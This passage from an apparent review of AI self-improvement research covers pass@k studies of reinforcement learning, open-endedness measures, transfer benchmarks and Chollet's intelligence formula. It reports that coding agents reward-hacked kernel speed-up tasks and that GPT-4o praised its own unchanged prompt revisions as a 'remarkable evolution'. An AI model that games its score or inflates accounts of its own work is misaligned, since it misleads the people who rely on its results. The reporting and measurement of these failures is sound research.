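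A hypothetical test has 100 problems. Before the loop runs, the model has a 0.6 chance per attempt of solving each of 50 problems, a 0.05 chance for each of another 30, and no chance for the remaining 20. Afterwards, the three chances are 0.95, 0.01 and 0.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k before | pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 51.1% | 50.9% |
| 64 | 78.9% | 64.2% |
| 512 | 80.0% | 79.8% |

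The later model is well ahead with one attempt per problem, but the lead is gone by the third. At 64 attempts it is well behind, because its solutions to the 30 harder problems have become rarer. With 512 attempts, it finds nearly all of them again. Neither model ever solves the last 20 problems. If the loop had raised the chance of solving five of those to 0.2 on each attempt, the later model would end near 85% and the earlier one would never catch up.

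### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer. They compared models before this training (the base models) and after it on mathematics, code and problems with images. Both versions got the same prompts and, in most cases, between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem.

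The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Of 30 problems from a 2024 competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

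Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves and tested it at intervals on 821 held-out problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Training does not always lower pass@256, at least early on. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and the starting model's score fell within that range.

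By contrast, they found that a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every k. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues compared data sources, they found that solutions from a stronger model helped with hard problems, while self-training barely helped.

### Why rare solutions get lost

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these models, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. If r is an attempt's reward (1 if correct, 0 if not), the algorithm adjusts the model in proportion to

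(r − average reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

On problems the model rarely solves, every attempt usually fails, so there is no difference in outcome to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new line of reasoning give no signal.

The same network handles every problem, so training on the easier ones changes its behaviour on the hard ones, even when the hard ones provide no training signal themselves. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models this as a fixed total of probability divided among solution strategies that many problems share. Suppose most problems can be solved with algebra, but a few need a geometric argument. Rewarding algebra makes the model try geometry less often, so it solves those few less often.

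*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a remedy based on this account. The method trains the model normally on problems the base model often solves, and keeps it close to its original behaviour on the risky ones. In a study with 3,000 problems, ordinary GRPO lost rare correct solutions, while the modified version kept them.

### Longer training and harder tasks

Some researchers replied that these training runs had been too short, or had used tasks the base model could already partly do. Their main example was ProRL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), its developers argued that it could solve some problems the base model failed to solve even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that this gain came on tasks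 where the base model did poorly, particularly puzzles built from letters on a grid. In that paper's own experiment, reinforcement learning in stages brought a model to a 100% success rate on a family of artificial programming puzzles designed to need strategies outside the model's earlier training.

*AuXSpec* (2026) provides one of the clearest recent cases, on a more practical task. It describes a model with 27 billion parameters that turns descriptions of programs into precise specifications that a computer can check. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. The starting model solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than the trained one did in eight. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved.

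This does not quite rule out sharpening. The trained model's lead shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256. If it kept shrinking by 2.4 points with each doubling, the starting model would catch up at roughly 5,000 attempts. The lead may have shrunk only because the trained model had few problems left to solve, but finding out would require more attempts.

### Which crossings are real

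Both sides had mostly read the crossing of the two curves off a graph. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, worked out how to establish that two curves cross. The estimates for k = 100 and k = 101 use the same attempts, so separate error bars at each k cannot show a crossing. Yang required the trained model to be clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one, after correcting for testing every k at once. Yang tested nine public models at common limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. One narrowly met this standard, but none did after a correction for the number of models.

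The length limit can create or hide a crossing. An answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong, and base models tend to write longer answers. At a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), one base model failed to finish 31% of its answers and its trained version 12%. On the same 1,000 problems, the two models' curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed within the noise at 16,000 and crossed clearly at 32,000.

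Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems, excluding any that overlapped with a major training set. Each of four trained models and their base models made 128 attempts per problem, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The last column of the table is derived from the two before it.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Solved only by the base model | Solved only by the trained model |
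|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 | −2.0 | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 | 21 |

Only the two smaller models, one of which is ProRL, show a crossing that meets Yang's standard. ProRL may therefore have gained solutions to unfamiliar puzzles while losing some in competition mathematics, where its base model was already fairly strong. AceReason stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 128. If every gain at one attempt brings a loss at many, as the full title of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* claims, AceReason's loss must appear at some k above 128.

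The losses come from a small group of problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Yang calls problems like the second one "locked". On the locked problems, more than half of each smaller model's answers were a single repeated wrong answer, which in about half the cases was also the base model's most common mistake. Sharpening favours answers that are already common, and on these problems the common answer was wrong. When Yang gave the ProRL model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine locked problems, it still finished correctly only 17% of the time.

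Luck accounts for some of the entries in the last two columns. An unchanged model with a 1 in 128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt still has a 37% chance of failing 128 fresh attempts in a row. But many of the locked problems really are locked. In a related test, 13 of 22 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

Public models differ in their data, length of training and much else, so Yang also trained five copies of one small model. Four were trained with GRPO, and the fifth imitated 1,405 reference solutions. On 3,000 new problems, the GRPO copies fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and were 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096, though only one copy's fall below the base model met Yang's standard. The copy trained on reference solutions was 24 problems ahead at 4,096. Those solutions gave it lines of reasoning from outside the model, while the GRPO copies received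 only verdicts on their final answers. The GRPO runs were also 17 to 30 times shorter than those behind DeepScaleR and ProRL, so they provide little evidence about long training.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning on familiar mathematics mostly sharpens abilities the model already had, while letting it solve a few hard problems it couldn't before and making it fail on a few it could. The better evidence for new abilities comes from tasks on which the starting model was weak.

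### Lucky guesses and tiny chances

With enough attempts, a model can pass the test by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a question with four options, 16 guesses are almost sure to include the right one. The base model is also more likely to pass by luck, because its answers are more varied. In Yang's experiment, the base model gave 18 different answers to a typical problem, while the GRPO copies gave about four.

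Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On school mathematics, 24 of the base model's 25 such problems had at least one sound solution, as did 23 of the trained model's 25. On the harder competition, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore does not explain most of the base models' successes, but the competition sample is very small. Guessing is less of a concern with code, because a random program hardly ever passes a full set of tests.

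Another difficulty is that a claim about what a model can do in thousands of attempts has to be tested with thousands of attempts. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, we can say with 95% confidence only that its chance of success per attempt is below about 3/256, or 1.2%. Yang compares a chance of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 100,000. Both usually produce no success in 256 attempts, but with 4,096 attempts the first model succeeds at least once 98% of the time and the second only 4%.

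A nonzero chance of solving a problem also doesn't show that a model has the ability to solve it in any useful sense. A language model gives every possible word at least a tiny probability, so it could in principle produce any correct solution. AlphaZero began with random play. With about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position, random play would produce a particular sequence of 40 good moves about once in 10^62 games. If any nonzero chance counted as an existing ability, AlphaZero's training would only have sharpened what random play could already do, so that standard for new abilities is too strict.

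Repeated sharpening can also build an ability that the first model effectively lacked. Suppose a task has two steps, and a model gets each one right once in a thousand attempts. It then completes the whole task once in a million. If a loop can train the model on each step separately and raise each success rate to one half, the model will complete the task one time in four. This requires easier tasks that train each step, like the gradually longer sums used for the addition models.

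A claim of new ability therefore needs to specify how many attempts each model had and which tools it could use. For example, the claim might be that the later model solves in eight attempts what the first did not solve in 4,096. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts both attempts and rounds of tool use. Given 64 attempts at each comparison question, an untrained base model solved 6% without tools and 84% with one round of tool use.

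### Measuring novelty that continues

Pass@k compares two versions of a model on problems that people chose. Researchers in artificial life, the study of evolution in computer programs, had earlier asked whether a process keeps producing new things or only one batch. In the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed a set of activity statistics to answer that question.

The statistics track components, which might be species, genes or, in a self-improving agent, the routines in its code. Each component has a counter that goes up while the component is in use. Researchers use these counters to calculate how many components exist (diversity), how quickly new ones become established (new activity), and the average counter value (mean cumulative activity).

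Components can survive by chance, so the method needs a comparison run, called a neutral shadow. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes it as the same model with natural selection switched off. Births and deaths happen as before, but individuals reproduce at random. For an agent's code, the shadow would add and remove as many routines each round as the real loop, but choose them at random. If hardly any routine in the shadow lasted more than 12 rounds, one that lasted 30 in the real loop probably did something useful. The neutral shadow differs from the null loop described earlier, where the selection is real but all the proposals are equally good.

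Under one statistical test, evolution is unbounded if new activity never stops and either diversity or mean cumulative activity keeps growing. The fossil record meets these criteria. Well-known artificial worlds such as Echo and Tierra did not, but a later one, Geb, did, and its developer then looked for weaknesses in the test. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) calls the test the best available, though few researchers use it. It also notes that the statistics do not show whether new components build on earlier ones or merely recombine them. This is a serious omission for a self-improvement loop, where one hopes to find gains that build on one another.

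### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define continuing novelty through an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output number T after studying the first t outputs. The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later output T′ with

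ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).

It is learnable if studying more of the history always helps, so that for t < t′ < T,

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A system is open-ended for an observer if its later versions are harder to predict than its earlier ones, but become easier to predict as the observer studies more of the versions before them. Suppose someone who has seen ten versions of a chess program predicts the moves of version 20 with an error of 0.4 and those of version 40 with an error of 0.7. After studying 30 versions, the same person predicts the moves of version 40 with an error of 0.5.

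The second condition excludes noise. A television that shows random static soon stops being novel, because once the observer learns that it is static, there is nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it stays novel but is not learnable, because the observer can't use earlier channels to predict the next.

By this definition, Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended but narrow. It kept finding ways to beat human players, who in turn improved by studying its games. They also discuss AdA, an agent that learned a huge variety of tasks in a simulated world. AdA was open-ended for only about a month of training, after which its novelty began to level off. They attribute this to limits in the tasks and in the size of the network.

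The result depends on the observer. A mouse could not learn from a series of aircraft designs, and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in them. The result also depends on which features the observer tries to predict, so researchers who use the definition as an audit have to choose those features before the run.

### A prompt that never stopped changing

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes a case where the choice of features decides the outcome. Six language models each started with an empty system prompt, the instructions a model reads before every conversation. In each round, the model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed.

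GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, almost never stopped revising its prompt. Stroganov let one run continue to version 101. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but when the task was to improve itself, about 30% of its distinct words were typically new each round. GPT-4o described version 50 as a "remarkable evolution" in empathy and ethical innovation, but it had kept the same eight sections and replaced words such as "Enhanced" and "Adaptive" with "Unbounded" and "Dynamic".

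To test whether such changes affected behaviour, Stroganov took 20 of them and had GPT-4o answer a test question under the old prompt and again under the new one. GPT-4o then judged the two answers blind, once in each order. A preference counted only if GPT-4o chose the same answer in both orders, which it did for none of the 20 changes.

A more sensitive judge might have found small differences. GPT-4o's verdict flipped every time the answers switched order, so its choice depended on their position, and a bias that strong could hide a modest improvement. The other models also judged their own changes, which makes comparisons between models uncertain. Still, the same procedure detected differences for other models. Claude Opus 4.5's new prompts won seven of ten comparisons and lost one, mostly because of the first prompt it wrote, while GPT-5.1's won three of 18 and lost eight.

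An observer who counted words would have recorded novelty in all 101 versions, but one who tried to predict the quality of the answers would have found almost nothing new after the first few. Comparison with a neutral shadow, in which adjectives are swapped at random, would also reveal the problem, because the random swaps would produce much the same turnover of words. AM's late concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even, were also new but of little use.

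### Proofs of long-open problems

In 2026, AI systems proved several mathematical results that had been open for decades. These proofs are much better evidence of useful novelty than a changing prompt, because nobody had written them down before and the systems cannot have recalled them from their training text. If a proof checker has verified every step, the proof also cannot be a lucky guess.

But a model can find a new proof without gaining a new ability. A fixed model with a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt will probably find it in 30,000 attempts, if a checker picks out the right one. Because the model is fixed, finding that proof doesn't make it any better at finding the next.

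To connect such a proof to a loop, researchers would have to run an earlier and a later version of the system on the same open problems with the same budget, and find that only the later one succeeds. They would also have to show that the loop's own rounds made the difference, not a larger model or new human data. If the system then used its new theorems to prove others that it could not have proved without them, its discoveries would be building on one another, as AM's did for its first couple of hundred concepts.

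## Whether gains transfer beyond the training domain

Even a self-improvement loop that adds real abilities may add them only for the tasks it trains on. Gains transfer if they also appear on other tasks, and some transfer much further than others.

### Grades of transfer

Suppose a loop practises by fixing bugs in small Python programs. The nearest transfer is to new questions of the same kind, such as other bugs in similar programs. The next is to harder questions, such as bugs that span dozens of files. The third is to another task family, perhaps making correct programs run faster, and the furthest is to another domain, such as drafting contracts. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with one more level at the bottom, where the system repeats tasks it has already practised.

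Transfer is useful evidence against overfitting. If a loop has only learned the quirks of its own tests, or has kept changes that scored well by luck, its gain should disappear on other tasks. Transfer also matters outside research. The model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for AI systems that get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at most economically valuable work.

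But transfer does not rule out the other ways a self-improvement loop can fail. Eurisko worked in eight domains, but people supplied the knowledge for each. A general repair can also help almost everywhere once and then yield no further gains. For example, one edit made Fan and colleagues' model less likely to get stuck repeating itself until it ran out of space.

### From small puzzles to larger ones

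In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver works out who is who from their statements. A puzzle with n people has 2^n possible answers, so three people give 8 and eight people give 256. A program can generate new puzzles of any size, each with a single known solution.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. They used a closed loop, in which the model wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged each answer several times. The loop labelled an answer good or bad if enough of the verdicts agreed, and dropped it otherwise. Training made the good answers more probable relative to the bad ones. In a second version, the model revised its rejected answers and was trained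 on pairs of a rejected answer and an accepted revision. For comparison, Qi and colleagues trained the same models with the true solutions instead of the models' own verdicts.

The table shows average accuracy over all puzzle sizes after one round, for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. The second column of results uses the best of four agreement thresholds, so its figures are slightly inflated.

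| Parameters | Start | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revision | True solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model could not judge its own answers well enough to learn from them. The largest came within a point of what it achieved with the true solutions. For the middle model, the loop fell further behind as the puzzles grew:

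| People in the puzzle | Start | Own verdicts and revision | True solutions | Share of the gain from true solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 62.0% | 75.8% | 78.4% | 84% |
| 4–5 | 31.0% | 46.4% | 52.7% | 71% |
| 6–8 | 10.3% | 17.1% | 21.4% | 61% |

These shares are imprecise because most of the scores vary by two or three points between runs. The 12-billion-parameter model also does not show the same decline. Even with true solutions to small puzzles, the middle model still failed nearly four in five of the largest ones, so it would not have reached the top of the range with better verdicts alone.

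Each additional round helped less. With the simpler version of the loop, the middle model's average rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3% and 44.1%, and on puzzles with six to eight people it stopped improving after the second round. Adding one round with true solutions after the first round of self-training raised the average to 53.2%.

The loop improved accuracy on puzzles larger than any it had trained on. But the share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the loop mainly sharpened abilities the model already had. A model can therefore transfer its gains to harder questions without acquiring a new ability, if it already solves some of them occasionally.

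Training on 20,000 problems in mathematics and science, many of which have no answer that a program can check, produced weaker transfer. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on one set of competition problems and 2.9 on word problems with tables, but nothing on school mathematics. On Knights and Knaves, now a different task family from the training problems, it gained 2.2 points, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost half a point.

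### From one game to another

SelfImprove-Bench tests every grade of transfer with six computer games, each classed by whether it mainly requires exploration, planning or reasoning. It evaluates three loops that rewrite an agent's instructions, notes or code without changing its base model. One of them, Hyperagents, can also edit its own improver. Each loop practised on one game at a time, giving 18 loop-game pairs. The counts below come from the published scores.

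| Test | Comparisons | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Practised tasks again | 18 | 10 |
| New tasks at the same difficulty | 18 | 16 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 18 | 14 |
| Another game in the same class | 18 | 9 |
| A game in another class (Hyperagents only) | 8 | 5 |

The top row is not quite comparable with the others because its agents were tested partway through their practice. Gains became less common from new tasks to harder tasks to another game in the same class. On that other game, nine agents improved, seven got worse and two did not change, which is about what one would expect from edits unrelated to it. The last row does not continue the decline, but it covers only eight comparisons, all with one loop.

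Transfer sometimes worked in only one direction. All three loops that practised on a game called Hero produced agents that did better at Sweepmine, but the agents that had practised on Sweepmine did slightly worse at Hero. Hyperagents scored about as well at Farm after practising on Combat (1.191) as after practising on Farm itself (1.179). Two of the games had only five test tasks each, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

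### Large gains that mostly stayed at home

The Mendel Gödel Machine's gain was much smaller on other tasks than on its training tasks. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the system with an earlier self-improvement loop, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same starting agent and the same number of evaluations and edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine bases each edit on one failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare one agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, which should make it easier to tell a general weakness from a one-off failure.

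| Agent | Loop's own tasks | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.8% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 77.9% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2% | 26.7% | 55.0% |

Both outside benchmarks test repairs to large existing programs, while the loop's own tasks are self-contained exercises. The earlier loop gained 27 points on its own tasks and essentially nothing outside them. The newer loop's gains on the outside benchmarks are between a fifth and a quarter of its gain on its own tasks, measured in log-odds to account for the different starting scores.

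The gains outside the training domain are also less certain than the percentages suggest. The percentages are consistent with tests of 60 tasks, so the gains amount to six and eight extra tasks solved. If the errors were independent, neither gain alone would reach twice its standard error, but the combined gain would. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used few random seeds.

*RRSI* goes further by changing the suspected cause of poor transfer. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a loop that edits the software around a fixed model, Claude Opus 4.8, and scored each edit on 120 legal tasks. They then tested the final versions on 40 other legal tasks and three benchmarks of other professional work.

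| Version | Legal tasks used by the loop | Other legal tasks | Other professional work | Millions of tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Unrestricted loop | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unrestricted loop had the highest score on its training tasks. More than half of its gain there carried over to new legal tasks, but on other work the agent's score stayed within a point of where it started, while it used more than twice as many tokens. None of four earlier methods gained a full point on the other work either. Their averages ranged from 38.0 to 40.6, and two ended below the starting agent.

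RRSI restricts both what the loop may propose and what it may keep. Each proposal can contain only a limited number of separate edits, and the limit falls as the run goes on. Before the test, a critic, which is Claude Opus 4.8 again, reads each proposal and rejects any that mention particular tasks or answers. A clear gain in score, ΔS, must also justify the relative increase in tokens, ΔC, by satisfying

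ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS,

where β₀ and β₁ are constants that the researchers set using only the loop's own tasks. Components that have stopped producing gains become candidates for deletion. Without the limits on proposals, the average on other work fell from 43.6 to 41.9, and without the limits on acceptance it fell to 41.0. In both cases the score on the loop's own tasks went up. This is good evidence that the loop's freedom to fit its own tasks was what had hurt transfer.

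Models grade the legal tasks and at least two of the three outside benchmarks, so an agent might gain on all of them by writing in a style that those models score highly. Xia and colleagues therefore also ran RRSI on engineering designs, which simulators grade. RRSI gained 4.9 points on the loop's own designs and 4.3 on another engineering benchmark, so writing style can't explain all of its gains.

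### Outside gains that run out first

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-RSI*, tracked transfer from round to round. Their loop trains a 35-billion-parameter model to interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). In each round, the loop examines the model's mistakes on 3,000 feedback questions and builds three sets of 10,000 new training questions that target those mistakes, partly by altering real recordings. A program remeasures each altered recording to check that it shows the intended feature. The loop then trains one candidate model on each set and keeps the candidate that does best on a separate selection set.

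| Round | Errors on feedback questions | Average on seven outside benchmarks | Outside gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6% | 30.15 | – |
| 1 | 32.8% | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 26.8% | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 21.3% | 46.61 | 0.38 |

The gain on the outside benchmarks had nearly disappeared by round three, when four of the seven scores fell, even though errors on the feedback questions fell by five to seven points every round. Measuring only the feedback questions would therefore have missed the slowdown. The last benchmark gain is also well within the noise, since the average score after round one had a standard deviation of 1.4 across repeats.

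The stall was only partial, since two more electrocardiogram tests, not included in the average, rose in round three, one of them by four points. There was also some sign of the stall on the selection set, where the score of the model the loop kept rose by 2.4 points in round two but only 1.0 in round three. All these benchmarks cover the same medical subject, so even the loop's gains on outside benchmarks are no evidence about whether gains transfer to another domain.

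### AIDE² on four outside benchmarks

The best evidence for wide transfer comes from AIDE², the loop that rewrote a research agent's code while the language models stayed fixed. Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, the versions from steps 47 and 85, and Weco's production agent on four benchmarks not used in the run. Three belong to the same task families as the loop's own tasks. ALE-Bench has hard combinatorial problems from programming contests, and MLE-Bench and FML-Bench cover machine learning. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent must improve the code of a physics-based weather forecasting model, which is unlike any of the loop's own tasks. Each score below is followed by its standard error, and higher scores are better.

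| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, by more than three standard errors on the first three. Its results against the production agent, which took two years of human engineering, are more mixed. On the two machine-learning benchmarks, its lead could easily be due to chance. On ALE-Bench its lead is large, but the production agent did no better there than the stripped-down starting agent, so it was a weak baseline.

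Most of the transferable gains in the table had arrived by step 47. The second half of the run added 77 points on ALE-Bench but no clear gain on the other three.

Each agent attempted the single WeatherBench 2 task three times. Both evolved agents found much the same improvement to the forecasting code in every attempt, while the starting agent and the production agent each found a comparable one at most once. Together, the evolved agents succeeded in six of six attempts and the other two agents in at most two of six, a difference that would occur by chance about 3% of the time if all four agents were equally good. The loop probably made the agent more reliable at finding one particular solution, but one task isn't enough to tell how the agent would do in unfamiliar domains generally.

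Some of the loop's changes to the agent explain why its gains could transfer. The starting agent put its entire history into every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent uses a short summary instead, and its typical prompt is about seven times shorter on MLE-Bench and more than forty times shorter on the other three. Under a spending limit, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts. The final agent also divides its attempts among five strategies, from cautious edits to complete rewrites, while the starting agent always built on its best solution so far. These changes should help with almost any long search for better code, but gains from such fixes can run out because a prompt that is already short can't be shortened as much again.

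### Less reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Each agent received only its kernel's speed when run in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speed-up remained.

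Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the starting agent's work counted as reward hacking in 55%, the step-47 agent's in 39% and the final agent's in 32%, compared with 39% for the production agent. The loop had never included kernel tasks or selected against reward hacking, so the decline is an unexpected kind of transfer.

The fall from 55% to 32% amounts to nine of the 38 combinations. That would be about two standard errors if the combinations were independent, but results for the same kernel in different training programs are probably related, so the evidence is weaker. The final agent leads the production agent by only three combinations.

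Srikanth and colleagues could not determine which edits caused the change. One candidate is an instruction that the loop added to every request for code, which told the model that hidden data would decide its score and to prefer solutions that generalise. A rule against choosing solutions with one lucky score was not the cause, because a replay of the runs showed that it never changed a choice. If the instruction was responsible, the agent got better at avoiding one kind of failure because its loop happened to grade it on hidden data. A loop that graded agents on the scores they could see would have had no basis for keeping the instruction.

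### What a transfer test has to hold fixed

A transfer test should compare the earlier and later systems with the same base model, because otherwise a better model could account for the whole gain. Changing the model for both systems instead tests whether the new software works only with the model it evolved on. Liu and colleagues took an agent evolved with a Qwen model and ran its software with two DeepSeek models. Scores rose from 50.0% to 66.7% with one and from 45.0% to 75.0% with the other. But they used the same 60 tasks as the self-improvement loop, so overfitting to those tasks could have produced the same rise.

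The starting and final agents also need equal budgets. RRSI's final agent used 55% more tokens per attempt than the starting agent, so some of its gain on other work may come from the extra computation. The extra tokens can't explain all of that gain, since the unrestricted loop used still more and gained almost nothing there. AIDE² fixed the spending per run on three of its outside benchmarks and the number of steps on FML-Bench. Cheaper steps therefore can't explain the gain on FML-Bench, though five of the starting agent's 54 runs there ended early because of limits on prompt length.

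The hardest thing to control is what the base model has already seen. Public benchmarks may be in its training text, as Liu and colleagues concede for theirs. A later system that searches longer or queries the model more effectively might recover more memorised solutions than an earlier one, and its gain would then look like transfer. If both systems benefited equally, the difference between them would not be affected. Freshly generated puzzles avoid this problem, as do tasks that people wrote after the model's training data was collected.

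An agent tested on new tasks still has its base model's general knowledge. AIDE²'s loop included no weather model, but the training data for the agent's language model almost certainly covered numerical forecasting. Lenat had to type in 146 concepts before Eurisko could play Traveller, whereas a modern agent starts with most of what people have written on a subject. The loop improved the agent's methods of search and memory, and these transferred because the base model already had the knowledge they work on in each domain.

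All of AIDE²'s tasks also give the agent code and a number to improve. Chen and colleagues call it a scope gap when a claim about open-ended work rests on tests a program can run. Weather forecasting is a new subject for this agent, but the task has the same form as the others, so the result doesn't show how the agent would do on research where nobody has yet decided what to measure.

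## Whether the system learns new skills more efficiently

AIDE²'s language model was probably trained on text about weather forecasting, so the agent's success there is weak evidence about how quickly it would learn something entirely new. François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers should measure this speed of learning instead of skill.

Chollet's reason is that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task, without making it better at learning new ones, by building in knowledge about the task or supplying enormous amounts of training data. With enough of either, a chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. A self-improvement loop can easily raise skill this way because it makes its own practice material. After a million practice problems of one kind, the system will score higher on that kind whether or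 not it has become any better at learning another.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet separates the learner from the skill it produces. A training algorithm that can learn many games is a learner, and the chess-playing network that comes out of it is a frozen skill. The formula rates only the learner:

intelligence = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × G/(P + E)].

The average covers a stated scope of tasks, because Chollet thinks no system, humans included, learns everything well. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value one places on reaching that level. C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback the learner meets, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the learner to θ, so a learner that reaches θ half the time receives about half the credit.

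The other three quantities use K(s), again the length of the shortest program that outputs s. K(s | L) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when the program can also use L. Here s is the shortest solution to the task, L is the learner before training, and m is the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly.

- Generalisation difficulty is G = K(s | m, L)/K(s). This is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the learner and the simplest rule that fits the training situations. If that rule also works on the test, G is zero and the task earns no credit.
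- Prior knowledge is P = (K(s) − K(s | L))/K(s), the share of the solution that the learner contained at the start.
- Experience, E, is the relevant new information that the learner receives at each step, added up and divided by K(s). Repeated or irrelevant data add nothing.

Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. One learner starts with 200 of those bits and gets 300 more from its examples, and G is 0.4. Its ratio is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. A second learner reaches the same skill from the same amount of experience but starts with 600 bits, which lowers G to 0.2. Its ratio is 0.2/(0.6 + 0.3) = 0.22. Both would get the same exam result, but the second used its prior knowledge and experience much less efficiently.

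Anything a loop stored during its rounds is part of L when the test begins. If the rounds taught the system facts that help with the test task, P rises and G falls, so its rating can fall even though its score rises. If they taught it a better way of learning, such as changing one thing at a time, Chollet counts that as intelligence rather than prior knowledge, though he concedes that the line between the two is partly a matter of choice.

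No program can calculate K in general, so the formula is mainly useful for designing tests. Chollet draws some practical rules from it: testers should compare learners on the same tasks, state what prior knowledge the test assumes, and compare how much experience each learner needs to reach the same level of skill.

### A before-and-after test

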